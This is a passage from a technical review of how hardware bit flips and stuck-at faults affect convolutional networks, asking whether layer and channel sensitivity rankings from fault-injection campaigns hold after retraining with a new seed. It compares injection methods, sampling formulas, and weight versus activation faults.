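# Layer and Channel Sensitivity to Hardware Faults in Convolutional Networks: Training Run or Architecture?

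## Convolutional layers, hardware faults and the question of retraining

A convolutional neural network is a program, learned from examples, that classifies images using a long series of simple calculations. Cars and satellites run these networks on specialised chips, which sometimes malfunction. A particle strike can flip a bit in memory, or a manufacturing defect can hold a signal permanently at one value. Many of these faults do no visible harm, but others ruin the output, depending largely on where in the network the wrong number appears. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta et al., 2018), an early large-scale study, found that the rate of bit errors a network tolerates can differ by a factor of up to 2,781 between its layers.

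Engineers can exploit this unevenness by protecting only the most critical parts of a network or chip, which is called selective hardening. They identify these parts by measuring one trained network, and the results may not hold if they train the same design again from a different random start.

### How a chip computes a convolution

Each layer of a convolutional network takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and puts out another stack. One such grid is a channel, or feature map, and the numbers in it are activations. A colour image enters as three channels (red, green and blue); deeper layers may receive hundreds. Every output channel comes from one filter, a small block of learned weights, so a layer has as many output channels as it has filters. The value of output channel *k* at row *r* and column *c* is

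$$y_k(r,c) = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{u=0}^{n-1}\sum_{v=0}^{n-1} w_{k,i}(u,v)\; x_i(r+u,\,c+v)$$

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *C* input channels, *w*ₖ,ᵢ is the *n* × *n* slice of filter *k* that applies to that channel, and *b*ₖ is a learned constant called the bias. With 64 input channels and 3 × 3 slices, one output value takes 576 products. The filter then moves one position along and uses the same 576 weights again.

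After the sum, most networks apply ReLU, the function max(0, *x*), which replaces negative values with zero. Some layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In ResNets, skip connections add the input of one layer to the output of a later layer, so values can bypass the layers in between as well as pass through them. At the end, a fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight for every output, produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The architecture consists of the layers, their sizes and how they connect, but not the learned weights.

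An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, which it performs with multiply-accumulate (MAC) units. Each MAC unit multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical 8-bit design. The weights stay fixed in a grid of MAC units while activations flow from left to right and partial sums flow from top to bottom. Weights and activations are 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127. The accumulators, which hold the totals, are 32 bits wide because a single product can reach 16,384 and the sum of 576 products can exceed nine million. The chip then shifts each total right by some number of bits, rounds it, clips it to the 8-bit range and applies ReLU. The shift discards low-order bits and the clipping caps large values, so this step can remove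 or reduce some errors before they reach the next layer.

An accelerator's grid of multipliers is usually far smaller than the network it runs. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *Late Breaking Result*, ran ResNet-18 on a version of NVIDIA's open-source accelerator with eight MAC units of eight multipliers each. Those 64 multipliers serve one layer after another, so a single defective multiplier can put wrong products into many layers. When they corrupted one multiplier at a time, faults in some positions reduced accuracy more than others, with no clear pattern. These results show sensitivity by position on the chip, which coincides with the sensitivity of layers or channels in the network only when a fault stays within one layer or channel.

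### Faults, and what they do to a number

A transient fault comes from a passing disturbance, such as a cosmic ray, an alpha particle or a dip in supply voltage. A permanent fault lasts as long as the hardware does and usually comes from a manufacturing defect or wear. Researchers also describe faults by their effect on a bit. A bit flip inverts the bit. A stuck-at fault holds the bit at 0 or 1, so it has no effect when the correct value is the same as the stuck value.

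A brief disturbance can leave lasting damage in memory, so bit flips, like stuck-at faults, can cause lasting trouble. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) fired single electromagnetic pulses at a small commercial accelerator. At the most sensitive spots, 18 to 31 per cent of pulses pushed accuracy below five per cent, and it stayed there through every later prediction until the experimenters reloaded the model. The pulses did not harm the hardware but most probably corrupted the stored model.

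Simulations usually describe random flips with a bit error rate, the probability that any stored bit flips. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, a rate of 10⁻⁶ means eight flipped bits on average. The standard model assumes that each bit flips independently. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues call this a first-order abstraction in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), since real stuck-at cells, failed memory lines and bursts corrupt groups of bits together.

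The effect of a bit flip on a value depends on the number format. In 8-bit two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the eight bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 4, while flipping the top bit, which carries the sign, changes it to −128 + 5 = −123, an error of size 128. Sign-magnitude encoding instead uses the top bit as a minus sign in front of the other seven, so the same flip gives −5, an error of size 10.

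The choice between two's complement and sign-magnitude encoding matters for neural networks because trained weights cluster near zero, where flipping the sign bit in two's complement changes a weight most relative to its original value. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* that switching the weights to sign-magnitude let networks withstand bit error rates up to ten times higher.

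Bit flips can do more damage in floating-point numbers. A floating-point value is a sign, times a fraction between 1 and 2, times a power of two, and the exponent has its own bits. Flipping bit *p* of the exponent, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. The stored exponent is 126, which stands for 2⁻¹ because the format subtracts 127. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which makes the stored exponent 254 and the value 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half.

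The direction of the flip also matters. Turning a 1 into a 0 in the exponent shrinks the value towards zero, which is comparatively mild. But any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent position, and weights lie mostly between −1 and 1, so a flip in that position nearly always turns a 0 into a 1 and greatly increases the weight's magnitude. Physical experiments support this. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), one electromagnetic pulse sent some 32-bit floating-point weights from this range to magnitudes above 10³⁰, and turned more than one per cent of the weights into "not a number", the code for an undefined result. An 8-bit integer weight cannot grow this much because the format cannot represent such large values.

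Still, the arithmetic gives only the size of the error in one number, so the damage to a network has to be measured at its output. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) let bit flips accumulate in the weights of small 8-bit and 4-bit networks on a microcontroller, and the low-order bits caused most of the silent wrong predictions. Flips in the sign bit of the 8-bit networks rarely caused silent errors and tended instead to crash the program, which is at least a noticeable failure.

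### Measures of damage

The simplest measure of a fault's effect is the accuracy drop, which is the share of test images that the fault-free network classifies correctly minus the share that the faulty network does. It can understate the effect, because a fault that makes some predictions wrong may correct others by chance. The rate of changed predictions avoids this problem by comparing each prediction with the one the same network made without the fault. Jonckers and colleagues use this comparison to separate critical faults, which change the predicted class, from non-critical faults, which only shift the scores.

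A vulnerability factor expresses the same idea as the probability that a fault in a given structure changes the prediction. *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) computes it for single channels, layers and whole models, averaging over a layer's parts to get the layer's figure. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a feature map's vulnerability as the chance that an error arises there multiplied by the chance that such an error corrupts the output. It takes the chance of an error arising to be the map's share of all MAC operations in the network.

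Under the second definition, a layer can rank high simply because it does a lot of arithmetic. The architecture determines the amount of arithmetic, so some of the ranking is bound to return after retraining, whatever the new weights are. Anyone who reports that a ranking is stable should therefore say which kind of score they used.

The tolerable bit error rate is the highest error rate at which the loss stays within a set limit, and experimenters find it by raising the rate step by step. A high value therefore indicates a robust layer, unlike a high vulnerability factor, which indicates a fragile one. The limit can be very tight. The strictest used by Pyne and colleagues allows a relative increase of 0.5 per cent in the classification error, so a network that misclassifies 8 per cent of images may go to 8.04 per cent, which is four more mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. Averages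 can also hide large differences between runs. When Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50 at a rate of 10⁻⁸, most runs stayed reasonably accurate but some fell to nearly zero accuracy.

A sensitivity profile is the list of such scores, one per layer or one per channel, under a stated fault model. The fault model must specify which values the faults strike, their number format and how often faults occur, because changing any of these can change the profile. A layer or channel counts as critical if corrupting it reduces accuracy by more than a set threshold, or if it ranks near the top of the profile. Profiles are often uneven enough to help in choosing what to protect. Across the networks that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 30 per cent of the feature maps accounted for 76 per cent of the output corruptions on average, so duplicating the filters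 that produce those maps would catch most of the corruptions.

### What a new seed changes

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them using batches of examples taken in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A training run is the whole process, from the random starting weights to the finished ones. A new seed changes practically every finished weight, and with them the activations they produce. Accuracy usually changes much less. Pyne and colleagues trained VGG networks (a plain design without skip connections) with different seeds, and the networks' classification error ranged from 7.5 to 8.6 per cent.

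A new seed changes neither the architecture nor the training recipe. The recipe consists of the dataset, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the learning rate (how large the updates are), the regularisation (such as penalties that keep weights small) and the number format.

Jonckers and colleagues injected faults into LeNet, a small network, while it classified handwritten digits, and into a nearly identical LeNet trained to classify colour photographs. In the worst register, the share of faults that changed the prediction rose from about 2.5 per cent for digits to 30 per cent for photographs. They attribute the rise to the network's lower accuracy on the harder task. What a network has learned can therefore greatly affect its sensitivity to faults. But because the dataset changed, this comparison does not show how much sensitivity would vary between training runs that differed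 only in their random seed.

If two networks share an architecture and training recipe but are trained with different seeds, does the same fault model show the same layers and channels to be critical in both? If so, the pattern belongs to the architecture, or at least to the architecture together with its recipe; if not, it belongs to the training run. Pyne and colleagues found that the overall level of tolerance varies severalfold between seeds, but this does not answer the question, because a whole sensitivity profile can shift up or down without changing the order of its entries.

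Researchers lean different ways on whether fault tolerance depends on a network's architecture or its training run. Bacellar and colleagues study resilience as "a Structural Property of neural architectures" and trace it to features such as numerical precision, sparsity and depth. Pyne and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance may need to be tested again after every retraining, even when no setting has changed. Both positions rest mainly on the tolerance of whole networks, which leaves the question open for individual layers and channels.

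Companies retrain deployed models, and Pyne and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where assuming the same fault tolerance after an update may be dangerous. Suppose the car's computer duplicates the calculations of the ten most critical channels. If retraining changes which ten are most critical, the computer will keep duplicating the old ones and leave the new ones unprotected. If the sensitivity profile survived retraining, designers could measure it once and build the protection into the chip. Otherwise, they would need protection that software can move and a new fault-injection campaign for every update. Such a campaign can take days or weeks for a large network, according to Ahmadilivani and colleagues.

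Retraining may affect layer sensitivity and channel sensitivity differently. Each layer keeps the same position, size and neighbours in every training run. Within a layer, however, the architecture of an ordinary convolution treats all filters alike, and training determines what each one detects. Retraining with a new seed might therefore reproduce the sensitivity profile across layers but reorder the channel sensitivities within each layer.

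## How fault injection finds critical layers and channels

Engineers find the critical layers and channels of a trained network by deliberately introducing faults, thousands or millions of times, and recording how its predictions change. This series of experiments is called a fault-injection campaign, and its result is a sensitivity profile. Comparing the profiles of two training runs therefore requires a campaign on each, and both campaigns must measure the same thing precisely enough to distinguish a real difference from measurement error.

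### The steps of a campaign

A fault injection campaign starts with a fault model, such as a single stuck bit in a weight or a whole channel stuck at zero. The fault model determines the list of possible faults. ResNet-20, a small network with skip connections, has 268,346 weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, so there are 17,174,144 possible single-bit faults.

The experimenter runs the test images through the undamaged network and stores its predictions. The experimenter then inserts one fault, runs the images again, compares the new predictions with the stored ones, undoes the fault, and repeats these steps for the next fault. For a weight fault, the program overwrites one stored number, and the same damaged network can process every image. An activation exists only while the network is processing an image, so the program has to pause the calculation at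 the chosen layer, change the value, and resume.

At the end, the experimenter groups the results by layer or channel, computes a score for each group, such as the share of faults that changed a prediction, and ranks the groups from most to least sensitive. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested all 17 million faults in ResNet-20 with 10,000 test images per fault, which took about 37 days. Testing the 141 million faults in MobileNetV2, another compact network, took about 54 days. Few campaigns are this complete, but researchers can use the results of those that are to check methods that need less computation.

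### Software, circuit simulation and FPGA

The simplest campaigns run entirely in software. A tool such as PyTorchFI corrupts weights or activations inside an ordinary deep-learning program, so experimenters can start before anyone has designed a chip. But the simulation leaves out the circuit. On a real accelerator, a flipped bit in a register can corrupt several output values, or have no effect if the hardware multiplies the faulty weight by an activation of zero.

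A circuit-level simulation includes these effects. It uses the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies what every register holds at every clock cycle. It also covers control signals, which have no counterpart among a network's weights and activations. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two such signals in a square grid of MAC units. The first marks a unit's inputs as valid, and if it drops out for a cycle, the unit skips a product. The second makes a unit take over the running total of the unit above. If it switches on at the wrong moment, the error travels down the whole column, which makes the upper rows more critical than the lower ones.

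This level of detail makes simulation slow. When Tonetto and colleagues simulated a complete chip with an 8 × 8 grid, one pass through the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 took an hour and 16 minutes. Simulating only the grid cut this to 5.86 seconds. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), which studies a different kind of network that filters data at a particle detector, a full sweep testing one fault in each of the circuit's 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, even with simulations running in parallel.

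Tonetto and colleagues therefore run the network in software and simulate the circuit only for the small block of multiplications that contains the fault. Their campaigns took on average just 6 per cent longer than software injection, so they could compare the two approaches on ten networks. On average, 2.98 per cent of faults changed a prediction under software injection and 0.55 per cent under circuit-level injection, a more than fivefold difference. Two of the ten networks are vision transformers, which show the widest gaps. For the eight convolutional networks alone, the averages work out at 1.36 and 0.47 per cent, a factor of about three.

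The overestimate can change a ranking because it varies between networks, from 1.6 times for GoogLeNet to more than five times for two large ResNeXt networks. One of these ResNeXt networks ranks fourth most vulnerable of the eight convolutional networks under software injection but seventh under circuit simulation. Layers within a network could also change rank, since they too differ in how the hardware processes them.

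The third option is an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They load the accelerator's design onto it and add small circuits that overwrite chosen signals, so the faulty network runs at hardware speed. Masar and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, did this with the 64-multiplier version of NVIDIA's accelerator. Their added logic replaces the 18-bit product of any chosen multiplier with 0, 1 or −1. For a fixed error value, it added 18 lookup tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA, to the accelerator's 94,438. The chip classified 217 images per second, which is about 46 seconds for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they cite a software model of an accelerator that completes 5.8 simulations per second for only two layers.

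The Brno study used a single pre-trained ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 75.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. In 210 injections into randomly chosen multipliers, accuracy fell further as more multipliers failed. Masar and colleagues plotted their single-multiplier results as an 8 × 8 heat map, which showed no clear pattern. Some multipliers were more sensitive than others whichever of the three values the researchers forced on them, and the largest drop in accuracy came from the last multiplier of one MAC unit.

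With only one set of weights tested, these sensitive positions could come from either the way the accelerator divides its work among the multipliers or the particular weights that this network sends through them. Running a retrained ResNet-18 on the same FPGA would help distinguish between these explanations. Most of this research has the same limitation, because Ruospo and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, Ahmadilivani and colleagues, and Tonetto and colleagues all used pre-trained networks.

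FPGA results are also an imperfect guide to packaged chips. Faults enter an FPGA by different routes, for example through the memory that holds its configuration, so Kučerák and colleagues warn that the fault rates do not carry over directly.

### How many faults to inject

Since complete campaigns take so long, most experimenters inject a random sample of faults. Each injection either changes the prediction or does not, so the task is the same as estimating a percentage from an opinion poll. If a share *p* of all faults is critical and the sample contains *n* faults, the margin of error is

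$$e = t\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *t* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. Solving for *n*, and correcting for the fact that the total number of faults *N* is finite, gives the standard formula of statistical fault injection:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Nobody knows *p* before the campaign, so the safe choice is *p* = 0.5, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) and hence the sample as large as possible. For a margin of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, a very large population needs

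$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} = 9{,}604$$

injections. The size of the network hardly matters. ResNet-20, with its 17 million faults, needs 9,599, and a network ten times as large would need practically the same number. Only small populations bring the figure down noticeably: the first layer of ResNet-20 has 27,648 possible faults, for which the formula gives about 7,100.

These 9,604 injections estimate the critical share for the network as a whole, but they can't be used to rank its layers. The formula assumes that every fault in the population has the same chance of being critical, and Ruospo and colleagues point out that this cannot hold across layers if the campaign is meant to show how the layers differ. A random sample also distributes faults in proportion to the number of weights, so small layers receive very few. In Ruospo and colleagues' network-wide sample of 16,625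 faults, drawn for 99 per cent confidence, the first layer of ResNet-20 received 27, which gives a worst-case margin of about 25 percentage points for that layer.

The remedy is to apply the formula to each layer separately, or to each bit position within each layer. Ruospo and colleagues compared these plans with their exhaustive results for ResNet-20:

| Sampling plan | Faults injected | Average error per layer (percentage points) |
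|---|---|---|
| Every possible fault | 17,174,144 | none |
| One sample for the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19 |
| One sample per bit position in each layer, *p* = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 |
| One sample per bit position in each layer, *p* estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 |

The last plan needs fewer injections because it drops the worst-case assumption. It calculates how much a flip in each bit position would change the network's weights on average, and sets a low *p* where the change is small. The low-order bits of a floating-point number therefore need very few injections.

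Ranking channels takes far more injections than ranking layers. Mahmoud and colleagues count 53 convolutional layers and 26,560 feature maps in ResNet-50. At 9,604 injections each, ranking the layers takes about 509,000 injections and ranking the channels takes about 255 million. Measuring each bit position separately would multiply these counts by 8 for 8-bit numbers or by 32 for 32-bit numbers.

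In practice the worst case is too pessimistic, because the critical share is usually far below one half. If it is 1 per cent, 9,604 injections give a margin of about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. But channels next to each other in a ranking of thousands can easily differ by less than that, so part of the order will be due to chance, and only repeating the measurement shows how much.

### Scoring single channels

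The chance that an error in a feature map corrupts the output is the only factor that requires fault injection in the vulnerability score Mahmoud and colleagues published in 2020. They chose feature maps over single activations because an object that moves across the image excites different positions in the same map. A ranking of single activations would therefore depend on where objects appear in the test images.

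For each injection they picked a random activation in the map, corrupted it and checked whether the network now misclassified the image. Most of the time it did not, and such a run contributes very little to telling two robust maps apart. So they also measured the change in the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a fault lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The prediction stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511. The score of a map is the average size of this change over *n* injections:

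$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathcal{L}_{\text{fault-free}} - \mathcal{L}_{j}\right|$$

Because of the absolute value, a fault that makes the network more confident in the right answer also counts as damage.

The loss-based score needs far fewer injections to stabilise than a count of misclassifications. For ResNet-50, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same distribution of vulnerability as 2,048, a reduction that Mahmoud and colleagues put at tenfold. Running all 2,048 per map took them 35.5 hours on one graphics processor. They then chose which maps to duplicate, starting with the most vulnerable. In SqueezeNet, a small network whose maps differ greatly in size, this covered 90 per cent of the errors with less than 30 per cent extra arithmetic.

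An older, blunter approach holds a whole channel at a fixed value. Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, did this on an FPGA with small networks that use one or two bits for weights and activations. Their accelerator produces each activation by comparing a sum with stored thresholds. Setting a channel's threshold above every possible sum fixes its output at the lowest value, and setting it below every possible sum fixes the output at the highest. They tested every possible value in every channel of every layer, measuring accuracy on all 10,000 test images each time. They didn't need to sample because a layer has far fewer channels than bits.

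The one-bit network classified 79.22 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly without faults, and 73.01 per cent with faults in its most sensitive channel. A version with two-bit activations lost up to 10.81 points. Holding some channels at a constant value raised accuracy, in one case by 0.54 points.

Gambardella and colleagues used the results to decide which channels to triplicate, so that two correct copies can outvote a faulty one. The number of critical channels depends heavily on how large a drop in accuracy counts as critical. Of the 640 channels in the first five layers of the one-bit network, 386 lowered accuracy by at least half a point when stuck, 221 by at least one point and 70 by at least two. No channel in the last three layers lowered it by even half a point. Triplicating everything adds 200 per cent to the arithmetic, while triplicating only the 70 most critical channels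 adds about 50 per cent.

A ranking of single channels can mislead when one faulty circuit computes several of them. In the first layer of the one-bit network, a defective unit that served channels 24 and 38 would reduce accuracy to 66.86 per cent, a loss of 12.36 points. Holding any single channel in the network at the same value lowered accuracy by at most 3.92 points. Two faulty channels can therefore reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate losses, and a list of the worst individual channels does not identify such pairs.

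*FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020), a study of training that makes networks more tolerant of faults, repeated the campaign on a newly trained network of the same one-bit design. The worst channel fault reduced accuracy from 84.57 per cent without faults to 50.83 per cent. In both networks the worst case was a channel of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) stuck at 1, but it lowered accuracy by 6 points in the earlier network and 34 in the new one. This hints that the location of the weak layer can stay the same after retraining while the size of the damage changes. However, there are only two networks, and the new one's higher fault-free accuracy suggests that the training recipe had changed too.

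### Shortcuts

Several methods avoid most of the injections. The cheapest use gradients, which training software computes anyway. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. If a fault turns a weight *p* into *p*′, a first-order Taylor approximation predicts

$$\mathcal{L}(p') - \mathcal{L}(p) \approx (p'-p)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}$$

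Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, a method for detecting deliberate bit-flip attacks, considered a fault that reverses the sign of the weight. Then *p*′ − *p* is −2*p*, and squaring the predicted change and dropping the constant factor gives the score

$$S(p) = \left(p\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}\right)^2$$

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all of a network's weights. To rank layers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar averaged the five highest scores in each layer. In ResNet-20, the two layers with the highest averages were also the two that simulated attackers hit most often. But the attackers also chose their bits by gradient, so some agreement was to be expected.

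Gradient scores are less reliable for random hardware faults because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and faults can change values enormously, as Ahmadilivani and colleagues point out. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight moves it far outside the range where a linear approximation holds. To test the gradient method, Mahmoud and colleagues ranked feature maps by average gradient size, added up the maps' vulnerability in that order, and compared the resulting curve with one from a separate injection campaign. The average distance between the curves was 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.004 for loss-based injections. The gradient ranking was faster, taking 2.5 hours instead of 35.5 for ResNet-50. It may be accurate enough for a first look, but not for deciding whether two profiles differ.

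DeepVigor+, which Ahmadilivani and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps some simulation and replaces the rest with arithmetic. A faulty input to a convolution adds an error to the output, so the method calculates the errors that all possible bit flips would add, rounds them to powers of two and counts how often each size occurs. It then adds errors of different sizes to the output to find how large an error changes the predicted class. This short search replaces a separate run for every bit. If an output value tolerates errors of up to 8 in either direction, and 2 per cent of the possible flips cause larger ones, its vulnerability factor is 2 per cent.

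The channel scores differed by 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points on average from the results of exhaustive injection, which covered 15 per cent of the channels in six networks. This meets the usual target of one point. But the vulnerability of whole networks in the study ranges from only 1.19 to 2.76 per cent, so an error of nearly a point could easily reorder channels with similar scores.

DeepVigor+ reaches its reported speed by examining only a random tenth of the channels in each layer. It then finishes in 9 to 46 minutes and needs 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than the smallest sampling plan of Ruospo and colleagues. This sample is enough to rank layers, but it leaves nine out of ten channels without a score. The complete analysis took almost 22 hours for VGG-16 and 18.5 days for ResNet-34.

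The newest of these methods still injects faults but chooses them more carefully. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, start from the observation that the same bit flip can be harmless or disastrous depending on the number it strikes. For each layer and bit position, their program divides the range of stored values into intervals within which a flip has a similar effect on the number. It does this with a regression tree, a simple model that splits a range wherever the quantity of interest changes most. Each interval *k* then receives a number of injections proportional to

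$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

where *W*ₖ is the share of values that fall into the interval and *r*ₖ is a risk score between 0 and 1, computed from the size of the change. Intervals in which a flip is almost certainly harmless, or almost certainly harmful, need few injections because there is little left to learn about them. At the end the program weights the failure rate of each interval by *W*ₖ to obtain the rate for the layer and bit.

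On ResNet8, a network small enough to test exhaustively, TreeFI needed 34,934 activation injections and 28 minutes. The sampling plan of Ruospo and colleagues needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and its estimates were less accurate. Across five networks, TreeFI reduced the number of injections for activation faults by an average factor of 44.9 and a maximum of 72.1. The largest reductions were on the three transformers, while the factors for the two convolutional networks were 21 and 17.5. For weight faults the average factor was only 11.2, because weights within a layer vary less than activations do. TreeFI gives failure rates by layer and bit position, so ranking channels would require subdividing the layers further and running more injections.

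### What a ranking depends on

However precise it is, a fault-injection campaign measures sensitivity only to the kind of fault it injects. Zahid and colleagues found the most sensitive channel in layer 1 when channels were stuck at 1. When channels were stuck at 0, it was in layer 2, and layer 1 ranked third. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, found that vulnerability was distributed among the feature maps in almost the same way under three error models. But all three models corrupt single activations, and all three scores include the same factor for the amount of arithmetic, which makes the rankings more alike regardless of what the faults do. The result is therefore weak evidence about weight faults or stuck channels.

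A few bit positions cause most of the harm. In the exhaustive ResNet8 campaign of Bires and colleagues, the top exponent bit was among the most failure-prone. If it were the only harmful bit of the 32, a campaign that draws bits evenly would give a layer a score of only about 3 per cent, even if flipping that bit always changed the prediction. The score also depends on how many of the layer's values are below 2, since only these become extremely large when that bit flips. 8-bit integers have no exponent bits, so a campaign on them can rank the layers differently.

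The same faults can produce different sensitivity rankings depending on the metric. One very sensitive channel puts a layer at the top if the score is the worst accuracy drop, but barely changes the score if it is an average over hundreds of channels. Multiplying the damage by the layer's share of the network's arithmetic favours large layers, while dividing it by the number of weights favours small ones.

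The choice of test images seems to matter least for a network's overall vulnerability. Ahmadilivani and colleagues repeated their analysis with eight different batches of 100 images and saw negligible changes in the vulnerability of whole networks. Varying the batch size from 20 to 200 images changed it by less than 0.05 percentage points. They did not report whether the ranking of channels was equally stable. Mahmoud and colleagues reasonably left out images that the fault-free network misclassified. In a comparison of training runs, this rule would test the networks on slightly different sets, because networks trained from different seeds misclassify different images. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping only the images that both networks classify correctly.

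## Faults in weight inputs and faults in activation inputs

A fault can corrupt either input of a multiplication, the weight or the activation. The two errors reach different parts of the output, so injecting faults into weights can produce a different ranking of a network's layers and channels than injecting them into activations. If one laboratory injects faults into a network's weights and another injects them into the activations of a retrained copy, their rankings may disagree for reasons unrelated to the retraining.

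### How far one wrong number spreads

Suppose a fault adds an error *d* to one stored weight of filter *k*, at offset (*u*, *v*) in the slice for input channel *i*. The filter uses that weight at every position, so the output changes by

$$\Delta y_k(r,c) = d\;x_i(r+u,\,c+v)\quad\text{for every position }(r,c)$$

The other output channels use other filters and stay correct. If the fault instead adds *d* to the stored activation at row *p* and column *q* of input channel *i*, every filter reads the wrong value, but only at the few positions where it overlaps that spot:

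$$\Delta y_k(p-u,\,q-v) = d\;w_{k,i}(u,v)\quad\text{for every filter }k\text{ and every offset }(u,v)$$

A weight error changes one output channel at nearly every position, by *d* times an activation, whereas an activation error changes all output channels within one small patch, by *d* times a weight.

In a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 × 3 filters, 32 × 32 feature maps and zero padding that keeps the output the same size, a wrong weight can change all 1,024 values of one output channel, while a wrong input activation can change nine positions in each of the 64 output channels, or 576 values. Both counts are upper limits. An activation in the corner of the map affects only four positions per channel, or 256 values, and a weight error has no effect wherever the weight is multiplied by a zero activation.

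The two kinds of fault also differ in the signs of the output errors they cause. Activations are never negative after ReLU, so a weight error shifts every affected output in the same direction, much as a changed bias would. An activation error is multiplied by both positive and negative weights, so it raises some channels and lowers others.

An error that fills one channel reaches almost the whole output of the next layer, because every filter there takes every channel as input. The patch from an activation error grows more slowly, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 to 7 × 7, and would need 16 such layers to span a 32 × 32 map, though pooling reduces that number.

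Many architectures shrink the maps and add channels towards the output, which changes the reach of each kind of error:

| | Early layer: 64 channels, 32 × 32 maps | Late layer: 512 channels, 4 × 4 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |
| Stored input activations | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Outputs one weight can reach | 1,024 (1.6% of the layer) | 16 (0.2%) |
| Outputs one activation can reach | 576 (0.9%) | 4,608 (56%) |

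Other things being equal, when faults are injected one at a time, weight faults should be milder in the late layer and activation faults more severe there. This part of the profile follows from the layers' sizes, so it would reappear after any retraining.

The comparison changes when a campaign corrupts a fixed share of the stored values. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of how to divide a network between unreliable processors, corrupts each weight with a set probability and, in separate trials, each activation. At a probability of one in 10,000, the early layer above would have an average of 3.7 wrong weights or 6.6 wrong activations, and the late layer would have 236 wrong weights or 0.8 wrong activations. Multiplying each number by the reach of the value gives about 3,775 wrong products in all four cases, because both layers perform 37.7 million multiplications and each multiplication uses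 one weight and one activation. At a fixed rate, weight and activation faults therefore produce about the same number of wrong products, but the size and arrangement of those products differ.

Within a layer, the two kinds of fault have more in common. An error in channel *k* harms the prediction only to the extent that later layers rely on that channel, whether the error began in a weight of filter *k* or in a stored activation of the channel. All filters of an ordinary convolution read the same input channels, so none has more active inputs than the others. The two rankings of channels should therefore overlap. They may not match, because a weight error enters before the channel's ReLU, which removes it wherever the sum stays negative, while an error in a stored activation enters after the ReLU.

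### Stored values and multiplier inputs

These figures assume that the stored value is wrong and stays wrong throughout the layer. But a chip copies the value into several registers before it reaches the multiplier, and a fault in one copy affects only the products computed from that copy. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a weight register whose contents the chip uses four times before loading the next weight. A flipped bit in that register corrupts four outputs, while a software tool that flips the same bit in the stored weight corrupts the whole channel.

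He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, worked out this reach for every type of register in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, in a version with 16 MAC units. All 16 units receive the same activation and apply different filters to it, and each unit keeps its weight for up to 16 consecutive outputs. For a convolution, the results are:

| Position of the register | Value it holds | Share of all register bits | Outputs that one flip can change |
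|---|---|---|---|
| Before the on-chip memory | Weight | 4.8% | Every output in one channel |
| Before the on-chip memory | Activation | 2.5% | Every output that uses the value |
| Between memory and multipliers, or inside the MAC units | Weight | 21.6% | Up to 16 neighbours in one row of one channel |
| Between memory and multipliers, or inside the MAC units | Activation | 16.2% | 16 channels at one position |
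| Inside or after the MAC units | Partial sum or output | 37.9% | One |

Control registers make up the rest. Close to the multipliers, the gap between 1,024 and 576 outputs disappears, because weight and activation faults each reach at most 16 outputs. A weight error still affects only one channel, while an activation error affects several.

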